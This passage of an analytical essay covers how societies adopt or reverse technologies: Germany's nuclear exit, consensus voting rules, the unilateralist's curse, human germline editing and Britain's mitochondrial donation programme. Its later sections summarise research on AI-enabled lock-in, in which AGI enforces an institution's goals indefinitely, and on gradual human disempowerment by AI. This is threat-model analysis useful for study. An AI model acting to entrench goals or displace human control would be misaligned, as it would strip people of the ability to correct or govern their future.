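Germany's exit from nuclear power shows that a reversal can also be disputed. In 2000 the government agreed with the electricity companies to phase out reactors, which then supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

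The greater harm may have been to health. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared German power generation after 2011 with an estimate of what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Supporters of the exit can reply that renewable power has since grown greatly, and that the figures depend on how people value the small chance of a terrible accident. Germany still has the waste and may not choose a permanent site for it for decades.

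Reversal was easier where owners would soon have replaced their equipment anyway, where a substitute worked with the rest of the system, and where some powerful firms wanted the change. A government planning to adopt a technology step by step can check for these conditions before it begins. It can also require owners to save for closure costs while the technology is still profitable.

### Waiting entrenches the present system

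Delay can make an alternative more expensive to choose later, because the technology already in use gains from increasing returns while a society deliberates. In Arthur's model with two groups, if technology A's lead grows from 20 adopters to 40 during a delay, the subsidy needed to persuade someone who prefers B to adopt it rises from just over 8 to just over 18. The option value of waiting is then smaller than it looks.

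Energy is a clear example. A country that can't decide about nuclear power or wind farms still needs electricity, and if it builds a coal plant in the meantime, the plant may run for 40 years. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used for their normal lifetimes. That was more than scientists then thought the world could emit and still have a good chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The owners of that equipment also employ voters and pay lobbyists, so political resistance to retiring it early can grow along with the cost of doing so.

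Delay doesn't always close off later choices. Using bed nets for another five years while scientists study a gene drive doesn't make the drive harder to release later, though some villagers' children may die of malaria in the meantime. A society that wants more time can also limit what it builds during the delay. It might approve coal plants only for short periods while paying for trials of alternatives.

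## How much agreement should adoption require?

Somebody has to decide whether a society adopts a technology or waits, and some people will think the decision is wrong. If any laboratory may go ahead on its own, everyone else has to live with its mistakes. If everybody must agree first, one objector can keep a useful technology from the people who need it. Most real rules fall between these extremes.

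### The cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing which votes they would lose. The harm this person can expect from other members' votes shrinks as the share of votes needed for a decision rises, and it disappears under unanimity, because anyone can veto. But reaching agreement takes time and bargaining, and it gets much harder as the required share nears 100 percent, since each of the last few people can hold out for a concession. The best rule minimizes the total burden of expected harm and of the time and effort spent reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that rule should always be a simple majority.

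Let *s* be the share of the group that has to agree. Suppose the expected harm from being outvoted is *A*(1 − *s*)², where *A* is the harm a person expects if anybody may act alone, and the burden of reaching agreement is *Bs*², where *B* is the burden of getting everybody to agree. The total is lowest when *s* is *A*/(*A* + *B*). If *A* is 90 and *B* is 30, the group should require three quarters of the votes, which gives a total of 22.5. A simple majority and unanimity would each give 30. If a more dangerous technology raised *A* to 270, the best share would be 90 percent.

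This partly supports the consensus-first view, because it justifies requiring more agreement when a technology can do more harm to people who voted against it. But the political scientist Douglas Rae objected in the 1970s that a veto protects people only from new decisions, not from harm that the present situation does them. The couple with sickle cell anaemia, for example, lose something when other people block embryo editing. If blocked decisions add a harm of *Cs*², the best share falls to *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C*). With *A* at 90, *B* at 30 and *C* at 60, the best share is one half again.

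The theory also counts only the members of the group, so it leaves out many of the people who bear spillover risk.

### Five judges

Buchanan and Tullock were mainly concerned with people who want different things. But people who all want the common good can still disagree, because some of them are mistaken. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several well-meaning people who can each launch a project alone. The most optimistic person decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have overestimated the project's value, a problem the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

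Suppose five people judge a project independently, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If any one of them may launch it, a bad project is avoided only when all five judge it correctly. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the bad project goes ahead 41 percent of the time. If all five must agree, a good project also needs five correct judgments, so at least one mistaken veto blocks it 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same problem in reverse, and give the UN Security Council as an example.

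Under majority rule, the group decides wrongly only when at least three of the five are wrong, which happens about 0.9 percent of the time, whether the project is good or bad.

| Votes needed | Bad project goes ahead | Good project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority isn't always the best requirement, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three is better only when launching a bad project does more than 9 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Requiring all five votes instead of four is better only when launching a bad project does more than 729 times as much harm. A trial of embryo editing with 20 couples might meet the first condition, but it is hard to see how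 it could meet the second. A technology that might kill everyone could meet both.

These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. In practice, they may all have read the same flawed study or belong to the same profession. Suppose that half the time all five share one opinion, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The error under majority rule rises from 0.9 to 5.4 percent, and the chance that a bad project gets past all five rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 20. If only one vote is needed, however, the chance of a bad project going ahead falls from 41 to 25 percent, because with fewer separate opinions there are fewer chances for someone to approve it by mistake. When the judges always share one opinion, every rule is wrong 10 percent of the time. Consulting people who think differently therefore protects a society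 from shared mistakes better than requiring more votes from like-minded judges.

People can also reduce the curse without holding a vote. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the values of projects and the random errors in people's estimates both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. More generally, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could act alone defer to existing laws if these would prevent the problem, or hold a vote among themselves. If they can't vote, each should imagine how the vote would go.

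National laws often fail to solve the problem, because the country with the most favorable view of the project will be the one to allow it. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other settlers could have done the same but hadn't. The release was a small step, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

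It is also unclear who should vote. If only people able to carry out the project vote, enthusiasts will be overrepresented, because sceptics tend not to build the equipment. But a vote among everyone affected may be impossible to organise.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their position, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, would probably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as its main argument. The pioneers of IVF, who went ahead without public agreement, could be another example. But successes of this kind may be easier to remember than failures, and people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The objection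 is also much weaker for technologies whose failures would be irreversible.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement in 1995. In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, people accept the same rule or decision for different reasons, or without settling their reasons at all. One person may support a law protecting an endangered species because the species is useful to humans, and another because God made it. Lindblom had noticed something similar about old-age insurance, but Sunstein also thought such agreements let people show respect for one another, since nobody has to hear that their deepest beliefs were rejected.

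In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Some people thought early embryos had no moral standing and others thought they had a great deal, but most of the committee could accept a clear limit. Three members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

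When people agree on a rule for different reasons, their agreement may give little guidance once circumstances change. For decades no scientist could keep a human embryo alive in the lab for close to 14 days, so the 14-day limit on embryo research did not restrict research in practice. In 2016 two teams came close to the limit, and people who had accepted it for different reasons began to disagree about whether to raise it.

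Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract phrase but disagree about what it requires. Many constitutions promise equality, for instance, but judges argue for generations about what that means. The scientists who met in Washington in 2015 to discuss gene editing reached this kind of agreement.

### How the consensus condition came and went

Earlier that year, Chinese researchers had reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have become babies. The summit's organisers wanted laboratory research to continue, but they wanted broad societal consensus and answers to the safety questions before anyone started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the National Academies statement, they called for consensus on each proposed use, so a society might approve edits against a fatal disease and still reject edits for height. They acknowledged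 that each country has the authority to regulate what happens within its borders, but pointed out that all nations share the human genome. They expected views to change and wanted people to revisit the question regularly.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies dropped the condition that clinical trials wait for public consensus. Its report on human genome editing said that trials might be permissible, after much more research, if they met ten criteria. One was the "absence of reasonable alternatives". Others limited editing to serious diseases and to changes that would give the child a version of the gene already common among healthy people. The committee still wanted the public to take part in reassessing the technology.

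Under this criterion, only couples with no reasonable alternative are eligible. But whether a couple has one depends on whether having a child from a donor's egg or sperm counts. The committee took the wish for a genetically related child seriously. Someone who thinks medicine has no duty to satisfy that preference could accept the same criterion and conclude that no couple meets it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV and their mother didn't, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases simply and much more safely by washing the sperm. One twin also appeared to have kept a working copy of the gene. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019.

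Many scientists accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus. In "Human Genome Editing" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2019), the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis asked which consensus they meant. Laws and guidelines leaned towards prohibition. Twenty-nine countries had ratified a European convention against changing the genome of any descendants, and in a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned it by law and four more in guidelines. Scientists disagreed over whether to impose a moratorium or set out a route to clinical use, and no one had systematically asked the public.

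He Jiankui's experiment also failed the ten criteria of 2017. A consensus condition and strict criteria would both have ruled it out, and he went ahead despite them, so the case is little help in deciding which one societies should prefer.

The second international summit was under way in Hong Kong when the news broke. The summit's closing statement called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", a route from the laboratory to patients, and didn't mention societal consensus. Baylis noticed that when the heads of three national academies wrote about the affair a few weeks later, they wanted agreement on how to proceed with heritable editing and no longer asked whether to proceed.

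In March 2019 Eric Lander, Baylis and 16 others replied in *Nature* with a call for a global moratorium. They proposed that countries pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, justified its decision, and found broad societal consensus among its own people. Several of the signatories had helped write the 2015 statement, but the consensus now had to exist only within one country, and national authorities would judge whether it did. Such a consensus is much easier to achieve, but people outside the country can no longer prevent the step, even though some of its consequences may eventually reach them.

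The 2020 commission then drew up its staged plan, beginning with couples who have no other option or almost none. Starting with them limits the number of people at risk and the danger to healthy embryos. When every embryo would inherit the disease, editing can't damage one that would have been healthy anyway. If only half would inherit it, a clinic that edits them all soon after fertilisation endangers the healthy half for no benefit. The commission wanted each country to hold a wide public discussion before deciding whether to permit editing, but it didn't say what the discussion had to conclude.

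### Is consensus a condition anyone can meet?

Baylis has consistently defended the consensus condition. She says consensus requires more than a majority but less than unanimity, and thinks the process probably matters most. In her view, people who have to reach consensus work together differently from a group in which insiders hold the power and outsiders shout to be heard. She suspects that some scientists dislike the condition because they would have to share their authority. She argues that the human genome belongs to everyone, so everyone should have a say in whether scientists alter it. She also argues that the discussion should start with what people want from the technology, if anything.

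R. Alta Charo, the law professor who co-chaired the 2017 committee, thinks global consensus is "simply impossible". She asks whether anyone would measure it by majority, polling or voting, and complains that critics used the phrase to demand an indefinite moratorium without saying what would end it. Baylis answers in Issues in Science and Technology that if consensus were unattainable, people could hardly have accused He Jiankui of violating one.

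This answer confuses agreement that public consent is needed with the consent itself. Most scientists apparently agreed that nobody should edit embryos without public consent, but the public may never give it. If consensus means that every major group has to agree, the arithmetic supports Charo. If 50 groups each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, the chance that at least one will block it is more than 99 percent. That calculation leaves out groups that object on principle, which no evidence about safety would satisfy.

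Baylis's argument about process is better. A government could apply it by requiring, for example, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot, a published reply to its conclusions and then a vote in parliament. People who lost would at least have been heard and have known when the decision was coming. But adoption would then depend on completing the procedure rather than on reaching consensus, and a large minority might still object when permission is given. Leaving consensus undefined gives the power to whoever decides whether society has reached it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which also makes consensus a condition for development, has the same problem.

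Charo's side also has a problem, because the experts who apply "absence of reasonable alternatives" have to make a moral judgement about how much a genetic tie is worth, even though the phrase sounds more precise than "broad societal consensus". Couples with the disease and people who object to editing embryos might reasonably want a say in that judgement.

### From moratorium calls to start-ups

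At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 several gene and cell therapy organisations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Companies that treat patients with gene editing have a commercial reason to support a moratorium, since a scandal over edited babies could damage their whole field.

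Other companies want to go ahead. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics with a similar aim. Around 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents attended a conference in Berkeley, California, where some were interested in making children more intelligent as well as healthier. Bostrom and colleagues worried about actors like these companies. Embryo editing could go ahead if just one company judged the risk acceptable and found a country that allowed it.

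The technology has also improved. The older editing method cuts both strands of DNA, which has sometimes caused the loss of a whole chromosome in embryos. *Base editing* changes a single letter without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used it on donated embryos. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge studied a gene that embryos need in their first days. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University altered two genes, one that regulates cholesterol and one for a form of haemoglobin. Both teams found less damage to chromosomes, but they also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. In some embryos, the edit didn't take effect in every cell, a problem called *mosaicism*. Egli compared the work to a long stairway on which scientists have climbed a few steps.

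The ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt that safety alone is reason to keep clinical use banned for now. She said researchers can't test it in pregnancy without creating a pregnancy and a child, and most couples can already avoid passing on a disease through screening. She also expects "slippage between treatment and enhancement", with rich parents improving their children while poor children fall behind. This is a slippery-slope argument, and the start-ups' stated interests make it more plausible than it was in 2015.

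National rules still mostly forbid heritable editing, and Hunt counts 70 countries that do so. In the United States, a clause in a spending law, which Congress has to keep renewing, bars regulators from considering applications for trials. China's 2024 ethical guidelines rule out clinical use. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions under which heritable editing might go ahead, although lawyers disagree about whether the country's health law forbids it.

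Laws on genome editing may be stricter than the public wants. Hunt reports that in a recent four-country survey on embryo research, most people in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported genome editing. But the survey was about research, so it is weak evidence that people would accept edited babies, and three western European countries don't represent the world.

The newest argument for relaxing the ban is that edits could be reversed. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), published in November, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that molecular ways to do this undermine the long-standing case for prohibition. The 2015 summit had objected partly because altered genes would be difficult to remove from the population. A reliable method of removing them would weaken that objection. But a method that only spares a person's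 children might do little for someone harmed by an edit made before their own birth. Each later generation would also have to choose to use the method, and some might not.

### Britain's mitochondrial donation programme

Britain used a different procedure for another heritable change, this one involving mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, compared with roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. Faults in these genes cause disease in about one in 5,000 births. Some of the people affected go blind, and some die early from heart failure.

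In Britain's method, *pronuclear transfer*, doctors fertilise one egg from the mother and one from a donor. Before the parents' genetic material has fused, they move it from the mother's egg to the donor's, from which they have removed the nuclear material. The child gets its nuclear genes from the parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor, though a few usually come from the mother.

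British authorities spent years on the decision. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, began commissioning scientific reviews in 2011. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, judged in 2012 that the technique would be ethical if it proved safe enough. The HFEA then ran a public consultation with workshops, a survey and open meetings, and reported general support. But in the government's written consultation on draft rules in 2014, more respondents opposed the technique in principle than supported it. People who reply to consultations aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show that most of the public was opposed, only that a substantial minority was.

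In February 2015 the House of Commons approved rules allowing mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed. Parliament acted while the Catholic Church still opposed the change and the Church of England still wanted more research first.

Permission came with strict limits. The Progress Educational Trust recounts that the last scientific review, in 2016, advised clinics to use the technique only to reduce the risk of disease, and only for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. The HFEA licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and has to approve each patient separately. An American committee had also suggested in 2016 that clinics transfer only male embryos at first. Men don't pass on their mitochondria, so any harm would have ended with one generation. Britain didn't adopt that limit, and four of the first eight children were girls.

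The results came out in July 2025. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* that doctors referred 196 women to the programme and that the HFEA approved all 32 applications it had decided. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that eight of the 22 women whose eggs doctors fertilised for the procedure became pregnant. Seven of them had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the other was still pregnant.

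All eight children, the oldest of whom was five, were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully. Another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. McFarland and colleagues couldn't tell whether the procedure had contributed to either problem, partly because IVF and the mothers' own illnesses also raise some risks. They now offer every child a heart examination at three to six months.

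In five of the eight babies, tests at birth found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5, 12 and 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood. These levels are probably too low to cause disease, but doctors could test only blood and urine, and levels may differ in the heart or brain. Hyslop and colleagues report that in one of six babies born elsewhere after a similar procedure for infertility, 40 to 60 percent of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother. If that mother had carried a serious fault, the baby might have become ill. Newcastle Hospitals therefore describes the treatment as reducing the risk of disease rather than preventing it.

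British rules meant to protect embryos also limited what scientists could learn from the Newcastle trial. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the rules prohibit testing the embryos for the mother's mitochondrial DNA, so the team couldn't tell when its share had risen.

Doubts have grown since. *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026) says recent data continue to raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease. UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks* reports that Bert Smeets, a geneticist at Maastricht University, worries that people see the technique as completely safe. Australia, which legalised it in 2022, is preparing a national trial that may provide better evidence.

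### Clinics beyond the regulator's reach

Britain's limits do not bind clinics in other countries. The first reported baby from mitochondrial donation was born in Mexico in April 2016, before the HFEA had licensed anyone. A New York clinic had created the embryo, and the doctors transferred it in Mexico to avoid American law. In 2017 a clinic in Kyiv used the technique to treat infertility in a woman who was not at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease.

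Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, summarises a *Nature* investigation that found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling mitochondrial replacement for this second use, to women without faulty mitochondria. The clinics say younger mitochondria will rejuvenate older eggs. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. There is very little evidence that the treatment works. In a 2023 study of 25 women, six had babies, and in a 2019 study of 30 women, one did. Neither study had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the women would have had a baby with ordinary IVF. Mary Herbert, who led the laboratory work in Newcastle, told *Nature* that selling the treatment on this evidence is fundamentally wrong.

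Another concern is that many children conceived in these clinics may have no long-term medical follow-up. Follow-up matters because mice with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy when young but developed heart and muscle problems as adults. These children's health could have shown whether the technique is safe for others, but its use is spreading faster than doctors are learning about its risks.

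The Mexican and Ukrainian births came before any in Newcastle, so Britain didn't create this market, though its success may help clinics advertise. Britain's careful decision didn't determine what other countries did, and demanding consensus in Britain wouldn't have either. Stopping the clinics would take an agreement between governments, or laws in the countries where they operate.

### What the two cases have in common, and where they differ

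Mitochondrial donation and germline editing both involve heritable changes meant for a few families with no good alternative. Britain required expert review, consultation and a majority in parliament before allowing mitochondrial donation, and the programme has so far stayed within its original limits. The 2015 summit asked for consensus before any clinical use of germline editing, and no country has licensed one. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that requiring consensus stops technologies that ordinary procedures would let through.

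But the cases differed in more than their decision rules. Mitochondrial donation replaces one naturally occurring set of genes with another and leaves the nuclear genes alone. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise the 2015 summit, calls it "totally different" from gene editing, according to the Advisory Board (2025). Parents can't use it to choose a child's height or intelligence, so adopting it leads less easily to the steps critics fear most. Britain also had a regulator that had supervised embryo research for 25 years, which most countries lack.

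Safety problems would probably have kept embryo editing out of clinics even if nobody had called for consensus. Requiring consensus may therefore have denied patients nothing so far and prevented little harm. If base editing becomes safe enough, the requirement will start to matter, because a couple who both have sickle cell anaemia, for example, would then be waiting only for other people's approval.

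The British programme is evidence that a democracy can permit a heritable change despite many citizens' objections and limit its use. It is weaker evidence that the decision was right, because the eight children are too few to rule out a complication that affects one child in a hundred and too young to show one that begins in middle age. With only eight births in a decade, the HFEA had time to react to anything that went wrong, and it could have withdrawn the clinic's only licence. A regulator would have neither advantage with a self-spreading gene drive.

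## Could a gradual transition fix the long-term future?

A society can take many steps, each as limited as Britain's mitochondrial donation programme, and find that together they have settled its future. Judging each step by its results may not be enough if their combined effect is permanent.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events this century could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. Some object that, extinction aside, the effects of anything people do now will fade over a million years. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Rulers have failed to control the distant future because they die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably follow their wishes after their deaths, but new technology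 might remove these limits.

### Lock-in and persistent path dependence

MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward. Defining it by how hard a situation is to change would leave out one of the cases that worry him most, in which rulers could change course but never want to.

He prefers to ask whether path dependence will persist. An effect counts if history could easily have gone another way, the effect will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good the future is. For example, whether the United States or China came out ahead could affect the value of everything that followed, even if the resulting world changed its system of government many times.

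He takes his preferred definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought dates to October 2022. They define a feature of society as becoming locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply, though the feature itself may keep changing. Lock-in is then a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

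### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, would let an institution pursue almost any goals for millions of years. MacAskill recounts how a dominant world power might use it to preserve a constitution:

1. Engineers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
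2. The government gives the AGI the means to enforce it. Police and military machines obey the constitution, and they watch for anyone who tries to build machines that don't.
3. Engineers store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, engineers reload the original and use it to check that the others still have the same goals.

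Digital storage makes the third step very reliable. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of holding a wrong value at some point in its memory. With three copies, a computer can use the majority value, which is wrong only if two copies fail at the same point. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and adding two more copies makes it hundreds of thousands of times smaller. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original training would be in every copy, so the method preserves the AGI's goals, whether or not its makers intended them.

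MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. But within four years of signing it, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. A stored AGI might answer such questions consistently, but nobody could check whether its makers would have given the same answers on matters they had never considered.

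Even without a single world power, two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, as long as each could verify what the other's machines would do.

### Long lives, designed minds and the stars

Death has so far limited how long a ruler's values stay in force. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar but milder effect, since people in power when it arrived might stay in power indefinitely. Such medicine would probably arrive as a series of treatments, each hard to deny to a sick person.

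Values can also persist if each generation designs the next. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could design citizens to be content wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents and companies that built their own moral views into their children and AIs could end the progress that comes when young people reject their elders' beliefs.

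People might also alter their own minds. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, whatever the evidence. MacAskill worries that communities might pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views the community currently condemns. Some changes would be self-perpetuating, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish.

Concentrated power would remove competition, another source of change. A world dictator could in principle give up power or think hard about ethics, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic. Even a world government with better leaders would have no rivals to pressure it into changing bad policies.

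Space settlement could make a division of power permanent even without a world ruler. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first can keep it. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, and allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever had the best rockets. MacAskill calculates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. He admits that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. His argument relies on people eventually running out of new technologies that could end the defender's advantage.

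Rulers might be able to turn temporary control into permanent control. A world government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure another 20, and then another 40, a process MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power declines. If the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in every stage, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting for ever. The decisive step could therefore be the initial grant of just ten years of emergency powers.

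### How much of the future is at stake this century?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. As a simple example, suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 0, with even chances. The variance is 50², or 2,500. If events this century shifted the odds to 79 to 21 (nearly four to one) in favor of either outcome, the variance would fall by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660.

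The figure is MacAskill's judgement. He introduces it as "my view" and doesn't derive it from data, and nobody has a sample of civilisations to study. He does cite forecasters who gave AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. But he says he is not very confident that the events he describes will happen. Someone could put the fall at a tenth without contradicting any evidence, and still think it worth some trouble to avoid a bad outcome.

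### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson says that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

The distinction matters because the remedies for the two problems conflict. People can guard against a takeover by keeping power divided. But stopping competition from selecting values would require a central authority to restrain the competitors, and that authority could then lock in its own values. Hanson thinks values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition.

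He also denies that immortality brings stability. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change, and software needs constant repair although it never ages. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers him. It distinguishes technologies that give rulers more control from conditions that reduce disruption, and it describes how an institution could consult an exact copy of its original self, which no city has been able to do. MacAskill says less about several immortal institutions with conflicting values, a case one reader of the newsletter raised. Such institutions might compete and evolve for ever unless defence is far easier than attack.

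Even people who take lock-in seriously have thought the evidence for it thin. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century may be the most important in history, called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He could link only to informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a strong case that stable institutions are possible. Hanson's doubts remain, because they are mainly about how likely anyone is to build such an institution and impose it on everybody else.

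### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if nobody seized it. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state through many small transfers to AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

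American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Companies produce what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working for companies. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, companies will have less reason to hire people, who will then have less money to influence what companies produce. Firms that require human approval for every decision will also lose business to firms that don't.

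Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so a movement that destroys its followers tends to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep harmful ones going even if those ideas destroyed their human followers. People would still have good reasons to use these systems, since an AI companion or tutor can offer patience that is hard to find elsewhere.

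Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, and if it had automated its army, there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

Changes in one area make changes in the others easier. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and on winning over the public. Some remedies create new problems. If the state gives everyone an income from AI profits, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

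All of this could happen without a plot, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The early results may also be good. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that judged each step by its effect on wages would see encouraging results for years.

Foresight might not help much either. Suppose 100 organisations can each gain 5 by handing a department over to AI, but with each handover, every organisation loses influence over society worth 0.1 to it. Each organisation is then 4.9 better off making the change than not, whatever the others do. But if all 100 make it, each ends up 5 worse off than at the start.

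*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes something similar in government. Once algorithms allocate resources, human deliberation starts to look like a wasteful delay, and officials cut it without meaning any harm.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, points out that deferring to an AI does harm when it distorts what people believe, value or do, but isn't harmful in itself. If people working with AI became more productive but their beliefs, values or actions also became more distorted, they could outcompete people working without it, and important work would move away from human values.

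Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still produce. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these should cause alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect a loss of human authority until people had ceded it, and says that this kind of loss still needs a formal definition. Without good measures, adopting AI in small steps can't reveal the harm.

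### Would people put up with it?

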